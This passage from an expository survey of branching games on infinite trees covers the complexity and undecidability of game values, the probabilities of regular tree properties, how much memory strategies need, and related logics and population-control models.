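The same construction with the players swapped decides whether Adam has a winning strategy. If neither player has one, the game is not determined in pure strategies, so the algorithm also decides determinacy. When the test in step 4 finds a tree, it yields a finite description of a winning strategy.

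### Why Adam's value is easier to compute

Przybyłko and Skrzypczak proved that when a nondeterministic automaton describes the objective, deciding Eve's pure value is complete for doubly exponential time, while deciding Adam's is complete for exponential time. An algorithm runs in exponential time if it takes at most 2 to the power of a polynomial in the input size. In doubly exponential time, the exponent may itself be exponential in the input size. A problem is complete for one of these time bounds if it can be solved within that bound and every other problem that can be solved within it reduces to it in polynomial time.

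The two bounds differ because of the form of the input. Step 1 needs an automaton for the plays that Eve loses, but the input describes the plays that she wins. Complementing a nondeterministic tree automaton can make it exponentially larger, and the emptiness test takes time exponential in the size of the larger automaton. When we test Adam's strategies instead, a strategy fails if it leaves Eve a play that she wins. The input automaton already recognises those plays, so step 1 needs no complement. If the input described the plays that Adam wins, the two bounds would be swapped.

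Step 3 also takes a complement, but this one takes little computation because the result may be an alternating automaton. In the acceptance game of an alternating automaton, both players can make choices at the same node, and exchanging their roles gives the complement. Step 1 can't use this shortcut, because an alternating automaton may examine the same node several times in different states, and it could guess differently each time which branch Adam removes there. A nondeterministic automaton examines each node once, so its guesses always describe a single reply.

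The same imbalance appears when only one player has moves on the board. If Eve is alone, she needs one play that the board allows and the automaton accepts, and finding one is no harder than solving a parity game. If Adam is alone, Eve wins only if the automaton accepts every play that the board allows. Przybyłko uses a board with four vertices on which Adam picks the label a or b, the play splits, and he picks again in each thread. He can produce every infinite binary tree with these labels. Deciding whether Eve wins therefore means deciding whether an automaton accepts all such trees, a problem known to be complete for exponential time.

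The lower bound for Eve's value is harder to prove. Solving games with one token is already complete for doubly exponential time if the objective is given by a formula of linear temporal logic, a common language for specifying programs. Such a formula can be translated into an alternating automaton in polynomial time, so computing either player's value is at least this hard when the objective is given by an alternating automaton. Przybyłko and Skrzypczak then convert any branching game with an alternating automaton into one with a nondeterministic automaton, in polynomial time and without changing Eve's pure value.

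The construction moves Adam's part of the acceptance game onto the board. The acceptance game is a parity game, so positional strategies are enough, and Adam needs only one choice for each node and automaton state. The new board adds side threads at every vertex, one for each state, in which Adam records these choices in advance. Eve cannot see the side threads, so she gains no advantage when Adam has to choose early. Her choices in the acceptance game become the guesses of the new, nondeterministic automaton.

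No such conversion exists for games with one token. For these games, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time with alternating automata and for exponential time with nondeterministic ones. A polynomial conversion would therefore make every problem solvable in doubly exponential time solvable in exponential time, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

Przybyłko also uses the gap between the two players to show that some branching games with regular objectives have no pure value. If every such game had one, Eve's value would always equal Adam's, and the exponential-time algorithm for Adam's value would compute hers too, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. The proof does not rely on matching pennies or any other particular game.

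### Spelling a word without seeing the coin

The problem becomes undecidable when Nature joins even a single player, so no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Przybyłko and Skrzypczak prove this with automata that read finite words of the letters a and b. For each state and letter, such an automaton has exactly two possible transitions, which lead to different states, so a word of k letters has 2ᵏ runs. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether there is a word on which more than half of the runs end in an accepting state. This follows from a theorem on probabilistic automata that Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010.

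Eve plays on the following board, here with different names:

| Vertex | Who moves | Where the play can go |
|---|---|---|
| Next | Eve | Round or Stop |
| Round | nobody (branching) | both back to Next and on to Step |
| Step | nobody (branching) | both to Letter and to Toss |
| Letter | Eve | a or b |
| Toss | Nature | 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each |

In every round, Eve adds a letter to her word and Nature adds a bit to its own sequence. The bit determines which of the two transitions the word automaton takes on that letter. Eve wins if she eventually goes to Stop and the resulting run is accepting. As in the number-picking game, this objective is regular because the letter and the bit of each round are next to each other in the tree.

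When Eve picks a letter or decides whether to stop, her own history shows only which round it is. A pure strategy therefore either fixes one word or never stops and always loses. Nature's bits make all runs on the word equally likely, so Eve's probability of winning is the share of runs that accept. Her value is above 1/2 exactly when more than half of the runs on some word accept. A computer could try longer and longer words and would eventually find such a word if one existed, but there is no computable limit on the length after which it could safely give up.

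The reduction would fail if Eve could see the bits. Suppose the word automaton ignores its first letter and moves to state A or state B, depending on the first bit. From A it accepts if the second letter is a, and from B if the second letter is b, regardless of any later letters. Half of the runs accept any word of at least two letters, and none accept a shorter word. Eve's value is therefore 1/2, and the answer to the question is no. If she saw the first bit, she would know the state and could choose the matching letter, so her value would be 1 even though no single word is accepted with probability above 1/2.

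If the bits were visible, the problem would also be easy to solve. The game would need only one token, which would move among the states of the word automaton. Eve would choose a letter or stop, Nature would choose the transition, and Eve would try to stop in an accepting state. Condon proved that positional strategies are enough in such games. A finite board has finitely many positional strategies, so a computer can calculate the probability of winning with each one and choose the best.

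Because Eve has no opponent, all six values are equal, and none of them is computable. If Adam plays alone against Nature, the same holds with the roles exchanged. The proof uses a fixed board and varies only the automaton that describes the objective. It requires an objective that combines the letter in one thread with the bit in another, which a game automaton cannot do. For objectives with a game automaton, Przybyłko gives an algorithm that compares the value with any threshold, even when Nature has moves.

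### Two blind choices in place of a coin

Choices by Eve and Adam can replace Nature's coin. A branching vertex takes the place of Toss and starts two threads, with Eve picking a bit in one and Adam picking a bit in the other. The objective treats the result as 0 if the bits agree and 1 if they differ. If either player picks with a fair coin, the result is fair whatever the other player does, because the other player's choice cannot depend on a bit in a different thread.

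The new game has no random vertices, but Eve's behavioural and mixed values in it both equal v, her value in the old game. She can guarantee as much as before by spelling the same word and tossing a fair coin for each of her bits, which is a behavioural strategy. If Adam tosses a fair coin for each of his bits, the results are as random as Nature's were, so no strategy of Eve's wins with probability above v. Tossing these coins is also a behavioural strategy, so Adam's behavioural value is at most v. His mixed value lies between his behavioural value and Eve's mixed value, so all four values equal v.

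An algorithm for any one of them would therefore decide the question about words, so no algorithm can compute mixed or behavioural values, even on boards without Nature. The pure values do change, because a pure strategy fixes all of Eve's bits and Adam can then reply so as to set every result as he likes. The automaton of winning strategies can still compute them.

The replacement works on every finite board. Mio had already removed Nature's vertices in a 2012 thesis, but the resulting objectives were too complicated for a tree automaton. Przybyłko's version keeps the objective regular and preserves all four values. If Nature's probabilities are not 1/2, a first step simulates them with fair coin tosses. For example, 1/3 is 0.010101… in binary, with 1s in the even places, so the simulation tosses a coin until it first lands tails and answers yes if that toss is even-numbered. The probability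 of a yes is then 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

### When only Nature moves

If neither Eve nor Adam owns a vertex, the value is the probability that Nature produces a tree with the required property. In 2016 this was the only case that Przybyłko and Skrzypczak left open. In the standard version of the problem, which has no board, every node of the infinite binary tree gets a label from a finite alphabet, independently and with equal probabilities. The task is to compute the probability that the tree has a given regular property.

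For example, label each node a or b with a fair coin. What is the probability x that some infinite path from the root has an a at every odd depth? Let y be the probability that a child of the root has the label a and begins a suitable continuation. At least one of the two children must succeed, and they succeed or fail independently. The same is true one level further down, after the child's own label has come out as a. This gives

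x = 1 − (1 − y)²

y = 1/2 × (1 − (1 − x)²)

The equations have two solutions in real numbers. In one, x and y are both 0, and in the other, x is about 0.704 and y about 0.456. The second is correct, because the probability that a suitable path exists down to a given depth falls towards 0.704 rather than 0. It is 0.75 at depth 1, 0.718 at depth 3 and 0.709 at depth 5. The exact value is irrational, because z = 1 − y satisfies z³ + z² + z = 1, which has no rational solution. *On the Problem of Computing the Probability of Regular Sets of Trees* (Michalewski and Mio, 2015) showed that regular properties of trees can have irrational probabilities, whereas regular properties of infinite words always have rational ones.

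The calculation is short because the two events to combine concern different subtrees. Michalewski and Mio solved the problem for game automata, which have only one state at each node. A general automaton may accept a tree if it accepts the left subtree from state p or from state q, and these two events concern the same subtree. Even if each has probability 1/2, the probability that at least one occurs can be anywhere from 1/2 to 1.

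Researchers extended the result to other restricted classes before solving the general problem. *The Uniform Measure of Simple Regular Sets of Infinite Trees* (Przybyłko and Skrzypczak, 2020) treats safety automata, which accept a tree whenever they have a run on it. With Niwiński, they also gave an algorithm for properties definable in a logic that quantifies only over finite sets of nodes. This algorithm appears in *Computing measures of weak-MSO definable sets of trees* (2024). *The Probabilistic Rabin Tree Theorem* (Niwiński, Parys and Skrzypczak, 2023) then solved the problem for all regular properties.

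Their algorithm follows all the states of the automaton together. For a random tree, let R be the set of states from which the automaton accepts it. An automaton with k states has 2ᵏ possible sets, and the algorithm works with the probability of each. The label of the root, the set for the left subtree and the set for the right subtree are independent, and together they determine the set for the whole tree. If the alphabet has n labels and P(S) is the probability of a set S, then

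P(R) = the sum of 1/n × P(S) × P(T) over all combinations of a label, a left set S and a right set T that produce R

Like the pair of equations for x and y, these equations can have several solutions, and the parity condition determines which one is right. It requires a least solution inside a greatest solution inside a least one, and so on, with one layer for each priority. The usual method calculates these layers by holding one set of trees fixed while recomputing another. This brings dependence back, because a tree is not independent of its own subtrees. Niwiński and colleagues instead keep a separate copy of each state for every priority, which lets them reorganise the calculation so that every step turns a single probability distribution into another. They then write the entire calculation as a formula about real numbers with addition, multiplication and comparison. Alfred Tarski's procedure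 of 1951 can evaluate any such formula.

The probability is therefore always an algebraic number, meaning a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, and a computer can compare it exactly with any fraction. The extended version, *On the Computability of Measures of Regular Sets of Infinite Trees*, shows that the number can be computed in triply exponential time and compared with a fixed fraction in doubly exponential space. The best known lower bound is only exponential time, so much faster algorithms may exist.

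The extended version also covers trees that grow by a random process, in which each state has its own probabilities for the next label and for the states of the children. A board with only random and branching vertices is a process of this kind, so the theorem settles the case left open in 2016. In the proof, each random step uses fair bits from an unused part of the coin-labelled tree. For example, a step that picks among 3 equally likely options reads the bits in pairs, as numbers from 0 to 3, and takes the first number that is not 3.

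In 2018, Przybyłko conjectured that all values of games on finite boards with regular objectives are algebraic, and the theorem confirms this for boards where only Nature moves. It does not help with games with players, since their values remain uncomputable. Niwiński and colleagues doubt that the theorem can be strengthened much, because closely related questions about probabilistic automata are undecidable, though the question is open for some logics, such as PCTL*, an extension of PCTL.

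In the later paper *Probabilities of Regular Languages of Infinite Trees*, Parys proposes a project to find properties whose probabilities are hard to work out by simpler means than the theorem on random infinite trees, since interesting examples are still missing. *Deciding Sparseness of Regular Languages of Finite Trees and Infinite Words* (2025) studies whether a regular property is vanishingly rare among finite trees or infinite words, and notes that the theorem cannot be used to decide this.

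For objectives described by nondeterministic automata, these are the answers to the question of whether a value is above 1/2:

| Who owns vertices | Strategies | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Eve | any | no harder than solving a parity game |
| Adam | any | complete for exponential time |
| Eve and Adam | pure | Eve's value: complete for doubly exponential time; Adam's value: complete for exponential time |
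| Eve and Adam | behavioural or mixed | undecidable |
| Nature and at least one player | any | undecidable |
| Nature | none needed | decidable in doubly exponential space; at least as hard as any problem in exponential time |

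## How much of its own history must a player remember?

On boards without random vertices, the algorithm for pure strategies produces a finite description of a winning strategy, even though the strategy must cover infinitely many possible histories. The usual measure of such a description is its memory, the number of states a finite automaton needs to carry out the strategy as it reads the player's own history.

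In a branching game, each thread runs its own copy of the automaton. When a token splits, both new copies start in the state the old copy had reached, and from then on each reads only its own thread. Suppose both edges from Split lead to Gate, and Eve has to send one token to Home and the other to Ditch. Two memory states are enough, because the automaton can stay in state 1 if the token goes left at Split and switch to state 2 if it goes right. Eve then plays Home in state 1 and Ditch in state 2. Adding threads does not add memory states, because all the copies have the same states and rules.

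### Visiting k targets

A game with one token is a branching game without branching vertices, so the memory it requires is also a lower bound for branching games. The exact amount is known for a simple kind of one-token game, in which Eve must visit each of k target sets at least once, in any order, and Adam tries to keep her from one of them. Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generalised Reachability Games* that Eve needs at most 2^k − 1 memory states when she can win. When Adam can win, he needs at most the middle binomial coefficient of k, which is the number of ways to choose half of the k targets (rounded down). These bounds are 7 and 3 for three targets, and 1,023 and 252 for ten.

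Eve's bound comes from storing the set of targets visited so far. There are 2^k possible sets, but she has already won once every target has been visited, so she never has to store the full set.

Adam needs less memory because he can play as if Eve has visited more targets than she has. If he can win from a vertex when targets 1 and 2 have been visited, the same moves also win when only target 1 has been visited. At each vertex, he therefore needs to track only the sets of visited targets from which he can win but could not if any other target were added. None of these sets contains another, so with three targets there are at most three of them, for example the three pairs. He can use the same three memory states at every vertex, because the vertex determines which sets they stand for. Eve cannot do the same, because if she assumes she has visited a target when she has not, she may never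 visit it.

Both bounds are the best possible. To show this for Eve when k = 3, Bose and colleagues use a board shaped like a flower. At the centre, Adam picks one of three petals. On petal i, Eve either visits target i and returns to the centre, or visits the other two targets and ends the game. She wins by returning the first time Adam picks a given petal and ending the game the second time he picks it, so she must remember which petals he has picked.

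Suppose she tries to do this with six memory states. Each state fixes a set of petals on which she would end the game. Seven sets leave out at least one petal, so at least one of them, say {1, 2}, is not fixed by any of her states. As long as she would return from petal 1 or 2, Adam picks such a petal, and she never visits target 3. If she would end the game on both, she would also end it on petal 3, because her set is not {1, 2}. Adam then picks petal 3, and the game ends without a visit to target 3.

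For Adam and k = 3, the board has three stages. Eve chooses a target to visit, then Adam chooses one, then Eve chooses again. Adam wins only by repeating Eve's first choice, because otherwise two targets have been visited and Eve visits the third. He therefore needs three memory states, one for each target Eve might choose first.

### Targets with two vertices

In Adam's example, every target set has three vertices, one for each stage. If no target set has more than two, nobody knows how much memory Adam needs or how hard it is to find the winner. If some fixed number of memory states were always enough for Adam, an algorithm could guess a strategy of that size and check it, which would improve on polynomial space, the best known bound for finding the winner. Löding gave an example in which Adam needs four states, and Bose and colleagues asked whether four are always enough.

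Neider (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Adam's Memory in Generalized Reachability Games*, gives a game with five target sets in which Adam needs at least five memory states to win, and another with six target sets in which he needs six. Neider found the games by computer search and then proved the bounds by hand. Some fixed number of states, six or more, could still be enough for Adam in every generalized reachability game he can win.

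Neider also refutes a conjecture that Adam needs only two states on boards without loops. In the counterexample, which has five targets, Eve first takes one of three paths and then decides which of two vertices Adam has to move from. His right move at one vertex depends on whether she has visited target 4, and at the other on whether she has visited target 2:

| Targets on Eve's path | Target 4 visited? | Target 2 visited? |
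|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | no | no |
| 2 and 3 | no | yes |
| 2 and 4 | yes | yes |

One bit would be enough for either vertex alone, but Adam has to store the information before he knows which vertex he will face. No two rows agree in both columns, so he needs three states.

### Why finite memory is enough without Nature

In a branching game without random vertices, a player who has a pure winning strategy for a regular objective, such as visiting k targets, has one that needs only finite memory. This is because Eve's winning strategies, drawn as trees, form a regular set. Rabin proved that every non-empty regular set of trees contains a tree that a finite automaton can generate.

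We can prove this with another game. Take a nondeterministic automaton that accepts exactly Eve's winning strategies. A builder starts at the root of an empty tree and chooses a label and a transition of the automaton. An inspector then chooses the left or the right child, and the builder continues there. The builder wins if the automaton's states along the inspector's path satisfy the parity condition. This is a parity game with perfect information, and its position is just the current state. If the automaton accepts at least one tree, the builder can win by copying an accepting run. The builder therefore also has a positional winning strategy, which fixes one label and one transition for each state.

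These fixed choices produce a single tree, which the automaton accepts because every path satisfies the parity condition. They also turn the automaton into a memory for Eve. It reads the directions that a token takes, its transitions give the next memory state, and the label determines which branch Eve keeps. She needs no more memory states than the automaton has states.

The other winning strategies may be much more complicated. For example, on the board with Again, Eve answers a yes-or-no question in every pair. Suppose she wins if she answers Yes infinitely often. She can then win by answering Yes only at the pairs whose numbers are squares (0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), but no finite automaton can carry out that strategy, because the gaps keep growing. The builder's strategy might instead produce "always Yes", which needs one memory state.

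The construction of the automaton bounds how much memory a player needs. If an automaton A describes the plays that Eve wins, Przybyłko obtains an alternating automaton for her winning strategies whose size is exponential in the size of A and polynomial in the size of the board. The builder's game requires a nondeterministic automaton, and converting to one adds another exponential increase in size. Eve's memory is therefore at most doubly exponential in the size of A and exponential in the size of the board. Adam's automaton can be built without complementing A, which is the first exponential step for Eve, so his memory is at most exponential in both sizes.

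The winner needs far less memory when the objective has a game automaton. The winner has a positional strategy in the merged parity game, where a position consists of a vertex, an automaton state and one of three marks. So if the automaton has m states, the winner needs at most 3m memory states in the branching game.

### Counting without limit

Finite memory can fail when the objective is not regular. Suppose Adam owns a vertex Wind, with a loop and an edge to Unwind, and Eve owns Unwind, with a loop and an edge to Home. Adam goes round his loop n times and then moves to Unwind. Eve wins if she goes round her own loop exactly n times before moving to Home, or if Adam never leaves his loop.

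Eve has a pure winning strategy, because she can determine n from her own history. But no strategy with finitely many memory states wins. If she has m states, at least two of the m + 1 numbers from 0 to m leave her automaton in the same state when the token arrives at Unwind. She then makes the same number of loops in both cases, so she is wrong in at least one. The objective is closed, because any mistake Eve makes can be detected after finitely many moves. A topologically simple objective can therefore still require unlimited memory.

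If the game instead split at the start, with Adam's loop in one thread and Eve's in the other, no amount of memory would help Eve, because her thread's history would contain no information about n.

On an infinite board, even a parity condition can require infinite memory. Grädel and Walukiewicz give an example in *Positional Determinacy of Games with Infinitely Many Priorities*. Eve moves from a vertex with priority 0 to a vertex with any odd priority, and Adam must then move back. Eve wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, or if no priority occurs infinitely often. She can win by visiting 1, 3, 5 and so on, once each, so that only 0 occurs infinitely often. With finite memory, she can choose among only finitely many odd vertices, so at least one of their priorities occurs infinitely often and she loses.

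If the smallest recurring priority determines the winner instead, every game with priorities 0, 1, 2 and so on has a positional winning strategy for one of the players. The usual translation between the two conventions fails here because it requires a highest priority.

### No computable limit when Nature moves

When Nature owns vertices, a regular objective no longer guarantees a computable bound on memory. This follows from the game in which Eve spells a word without seeing Nature's bits and wins if the resulting run of a word automaton is accepting.

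No algorithm can read the board and the objective and return a number m such that, whenever Eve can win with probability above 1/2, a pure strategy with m memory states does so. When Eve decides whether to stop, she can tell only the round number from her own history, so once her automaton repeats a state at this decision, it goes through the same cycle forever. With m memory states, she therefore stops within the first m rounds or never. If m could be computed, an algorithm could find out whether her value is above 1/2 by trying every word of at most m letters and counting the accepting runs. Przybyłko and Skrzypczak proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every such game.

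In any one of these games with a value above 1/2, Eve can beat 1/2 with finite memory, because some word beats 1/2 and she only has to spell it.

The memory Eve needs may also grow as her winning probability approaches the value. Suppose she wins if Nature has produced at least one 1 by the time she stops. She wins with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ if she stops after n rounds, and loses if she never stops. The value is 1, but no strategy reaches it, and each extra round she waits requires another memory state.

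### When the token is hidden

In a one-token game with hidden positions, Eve has to remember what she has seen and done in order to work out where the token could be. The standard method is the belief construction, in which the memory state is the set of vertices where the token could be.

For example, Adam secretly puts the token on A or B. In each round, Eve calls Step or Leave. Step moves the token from A to B or from B to C, and leaves it on C if it is already there. Leave takes it from C to Home, but from A or B to Ditch. Her belief develops as follows:

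1. At the start, the token could be on A or B.
2. After one Step, it could be on B or C.
3. After a second Step, it must be on C, so Leave is safe.

Each new belief depends only on the previous one and on Eve's call. If she could also see, say, the colour of the vertex, she would remove every vertex of a different colour from the set.

If Eve wants to be certain of reaching a target in a game without chance, she needs to remember only her belief, which is the set of vertices where the token could be. She has to succeed from every vertex in that set, however the token got there. But n hidden vertices allow up to 2ⁿ − 1 beliefs, one for each non-empty subset, which is more than a million for n = 20. Some games do require exponential memory.

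Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) proved in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* that, in games with chance, a pure strategy may need to remember more than the player's belief. For example, suppose a coin toss places the token on Red or Blue, and Eve cannot see which. In each round, she names a colour. If she names the right one, the token moves to Home with probability 1/2. In all other cases, it stays where it is. Eve can see when the token reaches Home, but until then her belief is always "Red or Blue". A pure strategy based only on this belief names the same colour every time, so it reaches Home with probability only 1/2. Alternating between the colours reaches Home with probability 1, but Eve has to remember which colour she named last, and her belief does not include that. Choosing the colour by a coin toss in each round also reaches Home with probability 1, and it needs no memory.

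Chatterjee and Doyen determined how much memory Eve needs to reach a target with probability 1 using a pure strategy:

| Who cannot see everything | Memory Eve may need |
|---|---|
| Eve | exponential |
| Adam | a tower of exponentials |
| both | finite, but at least a tower of exponentials |

The height of the tower grows with the game. Eve may need far more memory when only she sees everything than when only Adam does. A full view lets her win from more positions, but the strategies that win there can be much harder to carry out. Chatterjee and Doyen also refuted an earlier claim that exponential memory is enough when neither player sees everything and Eve randomises without seeing the results of her random choices. That case also requires at least a tower of exponentials.

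The belief construction does not carry over to branching games. Within a thread, Eve knows where the token is, because her history ends at its current vertex. She does not know where the other tokens are, and she cannot update a belief about them from round to round, because the game does not specify an order between moves in different threads. Berwanger and Doyen (2020), in *Observation and Distinction Representing Information in Infinite Games*, state the usual assumption for one-token games: if two histories look the same to a player now, they also looked the same in every earlier round. Eve's information then develops along a single line, so she can update her belief each round. In a branching game, her information develops separately in each thread. The automaton of winning strategies avoids this problem because it reads the strategy as a whole tree.

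### Goals about all possible futures

Eve's goal in a one-token game can also concern a whole tree, if it refers to the probabilities of what may happen next. An example is "the token reaches Home with probability 5/8, and at every moment it could still reach a green vertex". The logic PCTL can express such goals, which are called branching-time goals. Once the players fix their strategies, Nature's possible moves form a tree, and the goal is true or false of that whole tree.

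Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues proved in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (2006) that no algorithm can decide whether Eve has a winning strategy for a given PCTL goal, even if Nature is the only other player. The problem is exactly as hard as the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops) if Eve is restricted to finite memory, and far harder if her strategy may use the whole history. With finite memory, a computer can try every strategy in turn and will find a winning one if it exists, but it cannot always recognise that none exists.

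The proof needs only four kinds of condition: a target is reached with probability 5/8, with probability 1 or with positive probability, and a property holds forever with probability 1. Any number strictly between 0 and 1 could replace 5/8. Without the 5/8 condition, the problem becomes decidable in exponential time for pure strategies, and Eve needs only finite memory, exponential in the size of the goal.

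Finite memory may fail again if the goal can also say that a property holds forever with positive probability. Consider this board:

| Vertex | Who moves | Where the token can go |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | Nature | Rest or Brink, with probability 1/2 each |
| Rest | nobody | back to Toss |
| Brink | Eve | Toss or Ditch |
| Ditch | nobody | nowhere |

Starting at Toss, Eve wants a positive probability that the token never reaches Ditch although, at every moment, it still could. She has to keep taking risks, but the risks must shrink. In her first attempt, she goes to Ditch at the first visit to Brink. In her second, she goes there only after two visits to Brink without a Rest in between, in her third after three, and so on, where each visit to Rest starts a new attempt. The nth attempt ends in Ditch with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the token avoids Ditch forever with probability

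(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29

With finite memory, there are only finitely many combinations of vertex and memory state. From each combination that can lead to Ditch, the token gets there within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed positive probability. If Ditch always remains possible, the token therefore reaches it with probability 1, and Eve fails.

*Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) studies simpler goals in games that also include Adam. A goal combines conditions with "and" and "or", and each condition requires the token to reach a set of vertices, or always stay in one, with probability 1 or with positive probability. In general, these games are not determined, and it is unknown whether an algorithm can decide if Eve has a winning strategy. The problem is decidable, and exponential memory is enough for Eve, if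 no condition requires the token to always stay in a set with positive probability. That kind of condition forced infinite memory in the example with Ditch.

### A conjecture behind Rabin's theorem

Finite memory also helps to explain why tree automata are so useful. Rabin proved in 1969 that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about the infinite binary tree is true, provided the statement quantifies only over nodes and sets of nodes. The hardest step in the proof is complementing a tree automaton, which is also needed to construct the automaton of winning strategies. In the modern proof, an automaton rejects a tree if Adam wins a certain one-token game on it. Adam can win this game with finite memory, so a new automaton can guess his strategy and check it.

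In *Automata for MSO over Infinite Trees with Quantification over Borel Sets* (2026), Bojańczyk, Casares and colleagues try to extend Rabin's decidability proof to a logic that also quantifies over Borel sets of infinite branches. Saharon Shelah conjectured in 1975 that this logic is decidable too. Every step of the proof carries over except the one about finite memory, which they state as a conjecture.

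In these games, a token moves down the infinite binary tree, and a position consists of a node and one of finitely many states. Each move has a priority, and each priority has its own Borel set of branches. Eve wins if the token's branch belongs to the set for the largest priority that occurs infinitely often. By Martin's theorem, one of the players has a winning strategy. The conjecture is that the winner always needs only finite memory, with a bound that can be computed from the number of states and priorities.

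A node records all the turns that led to it, so even a positional strategy can use them. Memory is needed only for the earlier states and priorities. In one example, Adam chooses priority 1 or 2, and Eve then moves left or right. She wins if Adam chooses 2 infinitely often and she goes right infinitely often, or if both happen only finitely often. She can win by going right after every 2 and left after every 1, but both of his choices lead to the same position, so she needs one bit of memory to record his last choice. Without memory, her moves follow one fixed branch. If that branch turns right infinitely often, Adam wins by choosing 2 only finitely often; otherwise, he wins by choosing 2 infinitely often.

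Bojańczyk and colleagues prove the conjecture for one priority, where the winner needs no memory, and for two, where one bit is enough. In the proof for two priorities, Eve simplifies an arbitrary winning strategy by using the bit to switch between two aims, which are to produce priority 2 when the original strategy would have and to produce it no more often than that. With three priorities, the necessary memory can grow with the number of states, and the conjecture is open.

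If the conjecture is true, replacing arbitrary Borel sets with a much simpler class would not change which statements of the logic are true. That is a strong consequence and might count against the conjecture, although Manthe has proved the same result for a weaker logic about the order of the real numbers. Džamonja announced a proof of Shelah's conjecture in 2025, but Bojańczyk and colleagues were unable to confirm it.

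## When does seeing every subgame help?

However much memory Eve has, her history in one thread contains nothing about what happens in other threads after they separate from it. In the four-thread game, Eve picks the bits x₁ and x₂ and Adam picks x₃ and x₄, each bit in a separate thread. Eve wins if Adam's bits differ or all four bits agree. If she cannot see the other threads, the highest probability of winning she can guarantee with a behavioural strategy is 1/4.

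If she picks x₁ first and can see it when she picks x₂, she can toss a fair coin for x₁ and copy the result. This reproduces her best mixed strategy, so her behavioural value rises to 1/2. It cannot rise further because Adam can still mix 00 and 11 equally, which holds her to 1/2 as long as she cannot see his bits.

Adam's behavioural value stays at 3/4 because it depends on Eve's pure replies, and Eve never needs to look up her own earlier move when she plays a pure strategy. If Adam can see his own first bit too, his value falls to 1/2 and the gap closes.

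Suppose Eve also sees Adam's bits before she picks either of hers. If they are equal, she copies them, and if they differ, she has already won. Her value is therefore 1, and she doesn't need to randomise. Seeing x₃ alone is enough, because she can set both her bits to x₃. Then either x₄ agrees and all four bits match, or Adam's bits differ. But if she learns Adam's bits only after fixing x₁, he can set both of his to the value she is less likely to choose for x₁, and her value is 1/2 again.

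A player can see other threads only if the moves have an order, which branching games do not specify. If Adam sees both of Eve's bits before he moves, he wins every time.

### Two grandmasters

A chess player who knows only the rules can use a well-known trick to always score exactly one point out of two when playing two grandmasters at once. Abramsky (2013) uses the trick in *Semantics of Interaction* to introduce a theory that models computer programs as strategies. The player has White against Kasparov and Black against Short. Short opens, and the player makes the same move against Kasparov. Kasparov replies, and the player makes that reply against Short. The player keeps copying moves this way, so both boards show the same game, with the player on opposite sides. If one grandmaster wins, the player loses to him and beats the other, and if the game is drawn, the player draws with both.

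If the two boards are threads of a branching game, the player cannot copy moves between them. The right reply to Short is whatever Kasparov has just played, and the history of Short's board does not contain it. The player would also have to wait on one board for a move on the other, and threads have no common clock. Abramsky's rules for the combined game handle the timing by letting only the copying player switch boards. Abramsky also defines a "non-communicating" combination, in which only the opponent can switch. The player must then answer on the board where the opponent has just moved, and cannot first get a reply from another board.

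An exercise in the same text adds a second game against Short, in which the player again has Black. Short can open differently on his two boards, and Kasparov's replies then fit only one of them. Copying still guarantees a total of one point from the two linked boards, but it guarantees nothing on the third.

A perfect chess player would not need to look at the other board. Chess is a finite game with perfect information, so either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force a draw. In each case, perfect play as White on one board and Black on the other earns at least one point in total. Copying moves between the boards lets a less skilled player secure that point, but it doesn't raise the best total a player can guarantee.

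Seeing every subgame helps when the game on each board is undetermined, like the infinite games that Gale and Stewart constructed. Suppose Eve plays such a game on two boards, taking opposite sides. Neither side has a winning strategy, so if she commits to a pure strategy on each board that uses only that board's history, some replies beat her on both. If she can see both boards, she can copy moves between them and win exactly one.

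### Logics for games in parallel

Van Benthem, Ghosh and Liu (2008), in *Modelling simultaneous games in dynamic logic*, present a logic for games played in parallel. An earlier logic, for games played one after another, assumed that one player always has a winning strategy. That assumption fails in parallel play, because two one-move games side by side can form matching pennies, where neither player has a winning strategy. The 2008 logic therefore allows such undetermined games. It describes which outcomes each player can force, and the paper proves that its axioms are complete for finite games.

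A player's powers alone don't show how the player uses one game to win another. *Dynamic Logic on Games with Structured Strategies* (Ramanujam and Simon, 2008) makes strategies part of the language, so a formula can state that if the opponent played strategy s in one game, the player can secure some outcome by answering with s′ in the next. A logic published in 2010 combines game trees in sequence and in parallel, so it can express the position of someone who faces two grandmasters at once. The logic has a complete set of axioms, and an algorithm can decide whether a formula is satisfiable.

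### Controlling a population

A branching Markov decision process models a population of objects of finitely many types, such as cells with different mutations. In each generation, a controller picks an action for every object, such as a drug. Each object then produces a random set of offspring, with probabilities that depend on its type and the action. An object corresponds to a thread, its type to a vertex, and its line of ancestors to an own history. A branching stochastic game adds a second controller with the opposite goal.

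The controller can usually see the whole population and its entire past, unlike Eve in a branching game. Seeing across subgames requires a common clock, which the generations provide. How much this wider view helps depends on the goal.

Seeing every subgame does not help a controller who wants to maximise or minimise the probability that a population dies out. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis, 2012) cites an earlier theorem that the controller can attain the best probability by fixing one action for each type, without randomising. No strategy does better, even if it uses the full history of every subgame.

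For example, suppose Eve wants extinction and has two treatments. Treatment X kills an object with probability 1/3 and otherwise splits it into two copies. Treatment Y kills it with probability 2/5 and otherwise makes it immortal. The best probability q that the line of a single object dies out is the least solution of

q = max(1/3 + (2/3)q², 2/5)

The least solution is 1/2, and Eve reaches it by always using X. With ten objects, her best probability is (1/2)¹⁰, because all ten lines must die out. Her choice for one object matters only if all the other lines die out, so she can assume that they will.

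Etessami and colleagues approximate the best probability to within ε in time polynomial in the size of the process and in log(1/ε), which is proportional to the number of digits of precision. Their algorithm extends Newton's method to equations that contain a maximum or minimum. It does not compare the probability exactly with a given fraction, a problem at least as hard as some long-standing open problems about exact arithmetic.

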